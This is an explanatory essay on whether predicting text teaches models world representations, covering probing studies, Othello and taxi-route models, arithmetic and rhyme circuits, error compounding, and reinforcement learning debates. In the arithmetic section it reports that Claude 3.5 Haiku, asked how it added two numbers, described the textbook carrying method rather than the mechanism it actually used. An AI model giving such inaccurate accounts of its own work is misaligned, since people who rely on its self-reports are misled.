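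Outside information can reverse the predictor's conclusion only if its reliability exceeds the predictor's confidence. Suppose the predictor gives the alternating source a probability of 90 percent, and a tool that identifies the active source then reports "coin". If the tool is right 80 percent of the time, the probability of the alternating source falls only to 69 percent. If it is right 95 percent of the time, the probability falls to 32 percent.

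The predictor is well calibrated, because the source is the alternating one in 90 percent of the cases where the text looks like this. Corielli calls the predictor's confidence "false authority", but it is misplaced only from the viewpoint of someone who knows about the coin. The missing circumstances simply add to the entropy of the text.

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, derive a similar limit for what a speaker means. Write M for the intended meaning, U for the utterance and C for the context. The uncertainty about the meaning that remains after reading the utterance has two parts:

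H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The uncertainty about what an utterance means is the sum of the ambiguity that remains even for a listener who knows the context and the information that the context would add. Cheng and Cotterell prove that the greater this uncertainty is, the less often any system that sees only the utterance can recover the meaning, however much text it has trained on.

One study tested how accurately the intended pronoun could be identified in about 905,000 short lines from Chinese television subtitles. Mandarin speakers often leave out a pronoun when the listener can tell whom they mean, and about 20 percent of the lines did so. The estimated ceiling on accuracy was about 93 percent. If every line with a pronoun counts as correct, even a perfect system would recover only about two-thirds of the missing ones. A simple rule that copied the pronoun if there was one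 and otherwise guessed "I" scored 85 percent, and classifiers that used the internal activity of language models did little better.

The models in this test had at most 14 billion parameters and saw each line on its own. The definition of context here includes the earlier conversation, which a language model can usually read. Someone who read the whole script without seeing the picture could work out many of the missing pronouns. Cheng and Cotterell accept that text sometimes reveals a good deal about intended meaning, and suggest this may explain positive findings such as those Andreas collected. How much a predictor can infer about a speaker therefore depends heavily on how much of the surrounding text it has.

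## What trained predictors have been found to compute

Two networks can have the same loss and give the same answers to familiar questions even if one keeps track of what a text describes and the other applies thousands of narrow rules. To tell them apart, researchers look inside the trained networks, mainly by probing and intervention.

### Probing and intervention

During a forward pass, a network computes a list of numbers, called activations, at every layer and position. Suppose researchers want to know whether the activations contain the time of day in a story. They run the network on thousands of stories where they already know the time, save the activations, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the time from them. If the probe also succeeds on new stories, the activations contain the information. A linear probe only takes weighted sums of the activations, so it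 can do little computation of its own. A more powerful probe might work out the time itself, so researchers also train one on the activations of an untrained network for comparison.

A probe can succeed even if the network doesn't use the information, just as you can tell how fast an engine is turning from its sound even though the sound doesn't drive the wheels. To test whether the network uses it, researchers intervene by changing the activations to what they would be if the story took place at night instead of in the morning. They then let the network finish its pass and look at the predictions. If "moon" becomes more likely and "breakfast" less likely, the network was using that representation. Random changes of the same size serve as a control.

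### A board learned from lists of moves

Othello is a game played on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer to predict the next move from the earlier ones. Each token stood for a square. The network was not given the board or the rules, and its 20 million training games consisted of random legal moves.

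The trained network's top choice was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time. To check for memorization, the researchers trained another network without the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games. That network's top choice was still illegal only 0.02 percent of the time.

A probe with one hidden layer classified each square as empty, black or white with an error rate of 1.7 percent, compared with about 26 percent on an untrained network. The researchers then changed the activations until the probe's output showed a different color for one disc, which changes the set of legal moves. If the edited board had five legal moves, for example, they compared those moves with the network's top five choices and counted the mistakes. The edit reduced the average number of mistakes from 2.68 to 0.12. The method also worked on boards that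 no legal game can reach, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have learned those answers from statistics about which moves usually follow others, because no game in its training data led to such a board.

Linear probes had failed in these experiments, with error rates above 20 percent. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the probes failed because they classified discs as black or white, while the network represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The same internal direction therefore stands for black on one turn and white on the next. A linear probe trained to distinguish "mine" from "yours" was 99.6 percent accurate. The researchers could also flip a disc in the network's representation by adding a single vector at each layer, which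 reduced the average number of mistakes from 2.72 to 0.10.

The network's internal board doesn't explain everything it does. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable, more often toward the end. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it also has simpler rules for late positions, when most empty squares are legal moves anyway. But editing the internal board still changed its predicted moves correctly in late positions, so the network seems to use both methods.

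Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the test with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They report that all seven learned the board layout and represented it in similar ways, so the result is unlikely to depend on one network's design.

These experiments refute the claim that predicting a sequence can teach a network only which tokens tend to follow which. But random Othello suits the task unusually well, because the next token depends only on which moves the board allows, while in ordinary text it depends on many other things.

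### Good taxi routes and a bad map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues argued in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) that legal next moves are weak evidence of a world model. Their example is a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until all are full. A program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions without using any information about the board.

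"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" describes transformers trained on routes through Manhattan, mapped as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route consisted of a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "N" or "SW". One model was trained on shortest routes, one on shortest routes with simulated traffic, and one on random walks. The model trained on shortest routes without traffic found the true shortest path for 97 percent of new pairs of starts and destinations.

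The researchers then tested longer continuations. If two routes have led to the same intersection and have the same destination, any further directions that are legal after one are legal after the other. A model passes the same-place test if it accepts the same continuations after both routes. It accepts a continuation if it gives every turn a probability above 1 percent. If two routes have led to different places, some continuations are legal after only one of them, and the different-place test measures how many of these the model identifies. In a third test, the researchers simulated detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with the legal turn it had given the lowest probability.

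| Training routes | Legal next turn | Same-place test | Different-place test | Valid routes with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 10% | 20% | 6% |
| Shortest, with traffic | about 100% | 5% | 24% | 4% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Even the random-walk model produced valid routes only 51 percent of the time when detours replaced three-quarters of its turns. The researchers also tried to draw a street map consistent with its routes, but the map had streets running in impossible directions and crossing over other streets. When they used routes from the real map with random errors added at the same rate, the reconstructed map looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that the model was very far from having recovered the street map.

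Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map in the activations of the same random-walk model. They could read the taxi's position from the activations with at least 90 percent accuracy for 99.6 percent of intersections. When the taxi was one turn from its destination, they replaced its represented position with another intersection, also one turn away but in a different direction. In 200 such cases, the model chose the correct turn from the new position 93 percent of the time. It never chose that turn without the edit, and chose it only 8 percent of the time when the researchers used random intersections instead. The map was good but less complete for the streets between intersections. When the researchers inserted an intersection and a turn, the representation of the correct next intersection increased more than any other for 77 percent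 of streets.

Beckmann and colleagues attribute the bad routes to the model losing track of its position on this map. The model represents thousands of intersections as overlapping directions in a small part of its activations. Long rides that are still far from their destination are rare in the training data. On these rides, the signal for the true position weakens, and the model may act as if it were at a different intersection. This error often does no harm, because intersections with the same legal turns have similar representations.

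On this account, the same-place test mostly detects rides that are too difficult, not a failure to recognize the same place. In all 146 pairs of routes examined, the model had located both taxis at the correct intersection, yet 94 of the pairs failed the test. When the researchers continuously strengthened the signal for the true position, the model's score on the same-place test rose only from 0.52 to 0.69, and its success with detours from 63 to 72 percent. Errors in tracking position therefore explain some of the failures but probably not all of them.

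Vafa and colleagues' conclusion holds up much better for the two models trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could read the position to the same standard at only 13 percent of intersections in one model and 17 percent in the other. These models did use a representation of the direction to the destination, which apparently helped them plan without a good map. The model that found the shortest path 97 percent of the time was one of these two, so it had a poor map.

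The training routes probably explain much of this difference, since the random-walk model had the same architecture as the one trained with simulated traffic. But the random-walk model also had about three times as many routes to learn from, so the kind of route may not be the only cause. Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in Othello. The network trained on random games usually recognized when different openings led to the same board, while the one trained on far fewer games, all from championships, usually did not. People write web text for a purpose, so in this respect it resembles championship games and sensible taxi routes more than random ones, but it describes the same things from many more angles.

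The same paper tested language models on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 always found the arrangement when the clues fully determined it. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed, and scored only 0.21 out of 1. GPT-4 is an old model by now, but the result shows that a model can score perfectly on the ordinary version of a task and still be inconsistent in this way.

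### Orbits without the law of gravitation

Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by a force between the planet and the sun. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits would learn anything like Newton's explanation. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planets' positions. Its predictions explained more than 99.99 percent of the variation in position.

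They then gave the trained network small new tasks to see how it generalized from a few examples. A network that had organized its knowledge around masses, positions and velocities should quickly learn anything that depends simply on them. One task was to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between the planet and the sun, and G is a constant. After further training on 1 percent of the true forces in our solar system, the network still predicted the rest badly.

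The researchers also trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)). As a check, they trained another model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same search recovered Newton's law from its predictions.

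This is good evidence that the network didn't apply Newton's law to the new task, but the strange formulas mean little. A program that searches for formulas always returns one, and it can return a different one for each sample even if the network makes the same messy errors throughout. The comparison model also had an advantage. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit around a much heavier sun, so a network that sees only positions has little chance of inferring the mass it needs to calculate the force.

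*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the failure to how the original experiment turned positions into tokens. That experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token, so the network had to learn from scratch which intervals were neighbors. The network learned this only roughly. It represented a circular orbit as four fuzzy clusters, and distances calculated from that representation would be too inaccurate for Newton's law.

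Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, with some noise added in training to make long predictions more stable. They also varied how many past positions a network could see. Two positions are enough to apply Newton's method, because for a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

and the acceleration depends only on where the planet is now. When the networks could see only two positions, linear probes recovered the force almost perfectly (R² of 0.999, where 1 is perfect) and the shape of the ellipse less well (about 0.9). With 100 positions, the results were reversed. Probes recovered the ellipse with an R² of 0.998 and the force with about 0.9.

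These results come from probes without interventions, so they don't prove that either network used what the probes detected. Every orbit also had a sun of the same mass, which made the force easier to learn. But the networks that could see 100 positions predicted future orbits more accurately, which makes sense because fitting an ellipse to many points averages out the noise. A network learns whatever best predicts its data, so training for prediction alone would favor Kepler's description over Newton's, even though a physicist might want Newton's.

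The 2025 study by Vafa and colleagues also returned to Othello. Networks trained to report the board often reported a wrong one that had the same legal moves as the real board. Pretraining on the game didn't make a transformer better at giving the same answer to two move lists that led to the same board. On new tasks, the pretrained transformer scored 0.703, compared with 0.708 for one trained only on those tasks. A network may therefore use a representation of the board to choose moves without using it to learn other tasks.

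### Arithmetic and rhyme in language models

Researchers know less about large language models, partly because nobody has a complete list of the facts such a model might track. Arithmetic is an exception, since researchers know the correct answer and the possible methods.

In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues traced how several language models, including Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, do short sums. The models relied mostly on a small set of neurons that each respond to a simple pattern and make certain answers more likely. One neuron might respond when the answer lies between 150 and 180, for example, and another when it is even. Each pattern fits many answers, but together they usually single out the correct one. The researchers called this a "bag of heuristics", and found that it was already the main source of correct answers early in training. They found no general method like the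 one taught in school and no memorized table of answers.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku used two paths at once to add 36 and 59. One estimated the size of the sum, and the other worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. If the estimate narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the textbook method of carrying the one rather than these two paths. The part of the network that handled the last digits was also active in quite different texts, where the model reused the rule for tasks such as working out the year of a journal from its volume number.

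The same study found that the model chooses rhymes in advance. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The researchers found representations of "rabbit" and "habit" at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When they suppressed "rabbit", it wrote a line ending in "habit", and when they inserted "green", it wrote one ending in "green". A model that outputs one token at a time can therefore prepare for a word several tokens away. Prediction training plausibly encourages this, because guessing the rhyme helps predict the words leading up to it.

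In the study of line breaks, Anthropic's researchers examined a real case of next-token prediction, since a line break is itself a token, as Astral Codex Ten points out. Claude compares the current line's length with the usual width accurately enough to handle ordinary text. The researchers could disrupt this method by inserting "@@", a marker found in records of changes to computer code, which interfered with the parts of the network that track the line's length. Like the taxi model, the network had a suitable representation but failed to keep it accurate in an unusual context.

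Anthropic said its method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried, so the published examples may be unusually clear. Claude had also gone through post-training, so the findings don't show that prediction alone produced these mechanisms. Nikankin's results are better evidence on whether it can, because he and his colleagues followed the arithmetic rules through the training of a base model.

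### How far ahead models plan

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, tested whether a model's activations while it writes out a chain of thought contain information about what comes later. They trained probes to predict the final answer, the length of the reasoning and the next eight tokens from the activations at each point. They used 12 sets of problems and two models, Qwen3-32B and a smaller model they had trained with reinforcement learning to reason on these tasks.

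One task was to decide whether a digit appears an odd or even number of times in a list. The models counted through the list in writing. With Qwen3-32B, the probe's accuracy was still about 50 percent after the second-to-last digit, no better than guessing, and rose to 94 percent after the last. The whole list was in the prompt from the start, so a network that could count internally would have had the answer much earlier. In another task, deciding whether two points lie on the same loop, the probe could read the answer only after the model had written out a complete path or loop.

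On questions about common knowledge, by contrast, the probe could often predict the answer from the first few tokens of the reasoning, but it was less accurate than the model was when answering without reasoning. Xu and colleagues interpret the early signal as a rough impression of the answer, not the result of a hidden calculation. The models also encoded little information about how long their reasoning would be, except on tasks where that length depended directly on the length of the question.

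A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the information might exist in a form that the probe can't detect. Still, the results fit the limits on what a transformer can learn to do in one pass. They are also compatible with the rhyme experiment. To choose "rabbit" in advance, Claude only has to find a word that rhymes and fits the subject, but the answer to a counting problem isn't available until the counting is done.

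### Partial rules or a world model

One network can have both a world model and a large collection of narrow rules, so Nikankin's addition rules and the Othello board need not be evidence for opposite views of what prediction produces. In 2024, another group found that many neurons in the Othello network apply narrow rules, such as changing the color of certain discs when a particular square has just been played and its neighbors are occupied. Together, these rules produce and update the network's internal record of the board, which Li and colleagues had edited. The network has a world model in the sense that it keeps this record and uses it to choose moves.

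School arithmetic also combines narrow rules. A child learns 100 sums of single digits and a rule for carrying, which together are enough to add numbers of any length. By contrast, a neuron that responds to answers between 150 and 180 doesn't help with numbers in the millions. How general a set of rules is depends on how well they cover new cases and how reliably they combine, not on how many there are. Both are matters of degree, so "partial rules" and "world model" are better understood as ends of a scale than as rival theories.

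A network's place on this scale affects how it handles unfamiliar inputs. A network with separate rules for separate situations does well where enough of them apply but may fail abruptly elsewhere, as the shortest-route models did after a few detours. A network with a shared record can handle situations that never occurred in training, such as the impossible Othello boards, because its rules for choosing a move depend only on the record. It can still fail if it loses track of the situation, or if its record leaves out something that a new task needs but the training task didn't. For example, an ellipse predicts a planet's path very well, but not the path of a spacecraft that fires its engine. Liu and colleagues expect networks that represent forces to handle such cases better, but haven't tested this.

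Training seems to move networks along the scale. Beckmann and colleagues tracked a smaller taxi model during training and found that it learned which turns were legal before it could reliably tell individual intersections apart. At first it grouped together places that allowed the same turns, which is enough to predict the next token reasonably well, and it separated them later. Confusing two such places doesn't raise the loss on the next turn, only further along the route. Adding a second training goal, predicting the network's own next internal state, raised the share of street connections that a probe could recover from 82 to 95 percent. Next-token prediction can therefore produce a good map, but it isn't necessarily the most effective way to get one.

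Nobody has shown how far along the scale large language models are for most of what they write about. A good test would be to change one represented fact, such as who is holding a key in a story, and see whether the model's answers about doors, motives and later events all change to match. A recent study by Michael Lepori and colleagues suggests that the answers often might not, since it found that language models can build a suitable representation from the text they are given and still fail to use it when a task requires it.

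## How much of present ability comes from prediction

Today's leading models are first trained to predict text, and developers then train them further with reinforcement learning. The finished models also write long chains of thought and often have tools, such as a program that runs code. Their high scores on hard tests reflect all of this together, so the scores don't settle whether prediction leads to general intelligence.

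### What a test score combines

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, is a good example. One of its best-known results is on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions. Players have to work out the controls and the goal. People can solve every game.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports results for two harnesses, the programs that connect the model to the game. Astra's best score with the Standard harness, which treats every developer's models alike, was 62.7 percent. That harness keeps only the notes Astra selects to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

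| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

All of these scores are from one model, so the difference between 17.5 and 99.9 percent comes from how much it reasons and what it can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another setup, Astra could run code, and it wrote maze solvers and a program that checked its predictions against the game's actual results.

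Astra also scored 97.6 percent on the current version of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems that can take experts weeks, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). OpenAI reports 98 percent and credits reinforcement learning as well as pretraining for the model's abilities. Tools may matter on this test too, since Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes an evaluation in which older models could search the web and run code.

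These results are strong evidence that a system built on a text predictor can solve unfamiliar problems. They don't show how much the prediction stage contributed. To measure that, researchers would have to give the same tests to Astra's base model and to copies that had gone through only some of the later training stages. Even then, the base model might fail just because it continued the text of the puzzle instead of answering it.

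### Whether errors must compound

Yann LeCun, who founded Meta's AI research laboratory, argued in 2023 that generating text one token at a time has a flaw that more training can't fix. At each token, the model has some probability e of making a mistake that takes it outside the set of correct answers. If these mistakes are independent and the model can't undo them, the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

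P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

With an error rate of 0.001 per token, a 1,000-token answer has a 37 percent chance of containing no errors, and a 10,000-token answer has a chance of about 0.005 percent. Models now routinely write chains of thought of that longer length and still reach correct answers, so either the error rate must be far lower or at least one of the assumptions must be wrong.

Errors are unlikely to be independent, because one misunderstanding can cause many of them. Suppose a model still makes one error per 1,000 tokens on average, but its errors come in bursts of ten. Then 1,000-token answers contain 0.1 bursts on average, so about 90 percent of them contain no errors.

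The other assumption matters more for long texts. Suppose a model that is on track goes wrong with a probability of 0.001 at each token, and a model that has gone wrong repairs the mistake with a probability of 0.01 at each token. In the long run, the probability that it is on track is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.001) ≈ 91%

This figure doesn't fall as the text gets longer. If the model never repairs a mistake, the calculation gives LeCun's result again.

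However, next-token training doesn't guarantee that a model will recover from its own mistakes. During training on web text, the model always continues what the author wrote, so a mistake of its own can put it in a situation unlike anything it has seen. Recovery depends on the training data. The taxi model trained on random walks handled detours far better than those trained on shortest routes.

Reinforcement learning helps here because the model trains on text it wrote itself. After a wrong step, it usually has to go back and fix the mistake to earn the reward. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) cite DeepSeek's R1 as a prominent case of backtracking becoming more common during this training. Tools also help a model detect mistakes, as Astra's checking program did. LeCun's argument is therefore more convincing about base models than about the systems people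 now use, though it gives a good reason to expect trouble wherever a model has no way to check its work.

### Outplaying the players in the data

A model can also make fewer errors without any further training, if the routine that draws its tokens favors the most probable ones. The setting that controls this is called the temperature, T. It changes each probability p(y) to

p_T(y) ∝ p(y)^(1/T)

At a temperature of 1, the routine uses the model's own probabilities. Close to 0, it nearly always picks the most probable token.

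In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used this to train chess models that played better than anyone in their training data. The models had 50 million parameters and learned to predict the text of Lichess games, without seeing the board or the rules. One trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, another up to 1,300 and a third up to 1,500. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two played at around 1,500. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to take about three-quarters of the points in their games, so even the second model's improvement is substantial.

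This happens because weak players make different mistakes. Suppose players facing a certain position find the best move half the time and otherwise choose among ten bad moves equally often. A model that predicts them perfectly gives the best move a probability of 50 percent and each bad move 5 percent. At a temperature of 1, it plays as badly as they do. At 0.5, it plays the best move 91 percent of the time, and near 0 it almost always does, because lower temperatures favor the move that players choose most often.

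Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfect predictor sampled at a temperature of 1 can't beat the best player in its data, because its results are an average of the players' results. The proof assumes that every player is equally likely to have made the move in any position. In their experiment, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that Stockfish ranked best from 23 to 30 percent. The estimated probability of winning rose by only about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. Much of the improvement seems to have come from avoiding a few serious blunders.

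Voting doesn't help when most voters make the same mistake. If 60 percent of players fall into a trap, a model at a low temperature will fall into it every time. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them, perhaps because stronger players' mistakes are less varied. That group's moves were less varied, at least in positions common enough to measure.

This result partly answers titotal, who argued that a model trained on human games would play like a human and lose to Stockfish. The model can play better than the humans it learned from, but it was still more likely to lose than win against Stockfish's lowest level. Zhang and colleagues say their method only removes errors, and that they have no evidence of it leading to new abstract reasoning. The method works like a majority vote, which can't choose a proof that none of the voters would think of.

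### What reinforcement learning adds

If reinforcement learning only makes a model use its existing abilities more reliably, those abilities must have come from earlier training, which is mostly prediction. Arguments that reinforcement learning adds no new abilities therefore also support the view that present abilities come mostly from prediction.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started the current form of this dispute with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They studied training in which a program checks the model's final answers and rewards the model for correct answers. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its expected score on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

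The trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. This can happen if, for example, training raises a model's success rate on one problem from 30 to 90 percent but lowers it on another from 2 percent to 0. The model's average score then rises from 16 to 45 percent with one attempt, but falls from nearly 100 to 50 percent with 256 attempts.

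Yue and colleagues also found that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, although this test used only two problems. They concluded that the training mostly makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce. But training a model on solutions written by a stronger model let it solve problems it could not solve before.

A model given many attempts can also reach the right answer by guessing. Answers on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 percent of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted a problem as solved only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. By this measure, a model trained with reinforcement learning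 beat its base model on two years of AIME problems at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The advantage was less clear on easier problems, and there was none on the set where Yue and colleagues had found the 9-point gap.

Another language model judged the reasoning and may have preferred solutions in the style of trained models. Yue and colleagues had checked some of the hardest problems by hand and found that the base model usually produced at least one valid solution. They also found the same pattern in programming, where a wrong program almost never passes all the tests by luck. Guessing probably explains only part of their result.

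The difficulty of the training problems may explain much of the disagreement. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) trained small models from scratch on arithmetic word problems with 2 to 10 operations, so that everything the models had seen was known. The score was pass@128, the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts, with every step required to be correct. Reinforcement learning never improved this score on problems in the original range. But reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could sometimes solve, raised the score on harder problems by up to 42 percentage points. It also carried skills over to a different kind of story if about 1 percent of the earlier training data had involved that kind, but not if only 0.1 percent had.

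A 2026 study by Krishnamurthy and colleagues supports both sides. They taught models to solve arithmetic puzzles in unfamiliar symbols by working forward from the start, backward from the result, or either way, then applied reinforcement learning with longer puzzles. Models that knew one method leveled off at 50 to 60 percent accuracy, while those that knew both learned which to use for each puzzle and reached at least 95 percent. The models also got better at carrying out the methods they had, but the researchers saw no new method appear. *OMEGA* (2025) similarly found that accuracy stayed near zero in most settings where a problem called for a new strategy.

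One reason is that in this kind of training, a model learns by comparing its attempts at the same problem. If every attempt fails, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. When a model's success rate on a problem is 1 in 10,000, eight attempts will all fail more than 99.9 percent of the time. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, addressed this by adding a few solutions from a teacher model for problems at the edge of the model's ability. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The teacher's solutions may account for much of the gain, so this doesn't show what reinforcement learning can do alone.

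Rewarding individual steps is another way around the problem. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) proves for a simplified model that if only the final answer earns a reward, the number of attempts needed to go beyond the base model can grow exponentially with the answer's length. For example, an answer of 20 tokens with 10 options for each has 10^20 possibilities, but someone who learns after each token whether it was right needs at most 200 guesses.

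*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that rewarding partial progress raised the rate of a target behavior from about 0.5 percent to nearly 50 percent, after rewarding only the final result had failed. The paper presents this as evidence against the view that reinforcement learning only selects among behaviors the base model already has. But a behavior with a rate of 0.5 percent would appear at least once in 256 attempts about 72 percent of the time, so by the measure Yue and colleagues used, the base model could already produce it.

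The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as having an ability. A correct solution that a model produces once in 256 attempts is of little use unless someone can recognize it. But for the model to produce it even that often, earlier training must have contributed a great deal, because random text would almost never contain it.

Only part of that work can be credited to predicting web text. Before reinforcement learning, many developers also train models on carefully chosen problems and solutions, some of which may come from other post-trained models. Some of the "base" models in Yue and colleagues' programming tests had already learned to follow instructions. The experiments also used models with at most 32 billion parameters and far less reinforcement learning than a leading company can do. They make it plausible that Astra's abilities depend heavily on prediction, but they can't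 measure the size of its contribution.

### Learning what to do

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks predicting text is the wrong place to start. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that language models learn to predict what people would say, which is different from learning what will happen or what to do. An agent that learns from experience tries something, sees the result and can tell from its goal whether the result was good. Text shows what someone else did or said, and next-token training gives the model no goal in the world for judging what it reads.

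Text records results as well as opinions. The language models that picked out real neuroscience findings had learned something about what happens in experiments, not just how scientists write. But they learned it from experiments that other people chose to do and publish, and this kind of training doesn't show a model what would have followed from its own choices.

Patel replied in an essay the following month that imitation and reinforcement learning complement each other. He argued that reinforcement learning on hard mathematics wouldn't have worked without a model that already had a reasonable idea of how people solve it. The experiments on reinforcement learning support him, since a model that never succeeds gets no useful feedback. Sutton could still be right that prediction alone isn't enough. Astra tries things in ARC-AGI-3, sees what happens and changes its plan, but it may have learned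 to do so mainly from reinforcement learning.

Sutskever, who had argued in 2023 that good prediction requires understanding, also became more doubtful. In November 2025 he told Patel that models generalize dramatically worse than people do. He compared them to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes excellent at it, but has a worse career than a student who practices for 100 hours and does well. He thought models are like the first student because developers train them on so many problems like those in the tests.

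An obvious reply is that evolution gives people a head start. Sutskever granted this for vision and movement, but not for mathematics or programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for.

Astra's results are a more direct answer. With the Provider Adapter harness, it used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96 percent of ARC-AGI-3 levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure. The human players were members of the general public, not chosen for skill at puzzles, and the games were new to them too.

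However, this comparison counts only the actions taken during the game. It leaves out the text Astra was trained on and any practice it had on similar games, and Sutskever's comparison of the two students is about that kind of preparation. By Chollet's definition, which takes prior experience into account, Astra could learn a new game faster than a person and still be less intelligent. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals. A better test of Sutskever's view would have a model and a person learn a skill that neither had practiced in any form, but such a skill is hard to find because it would have to be missing from both the web and the developer's training problems.
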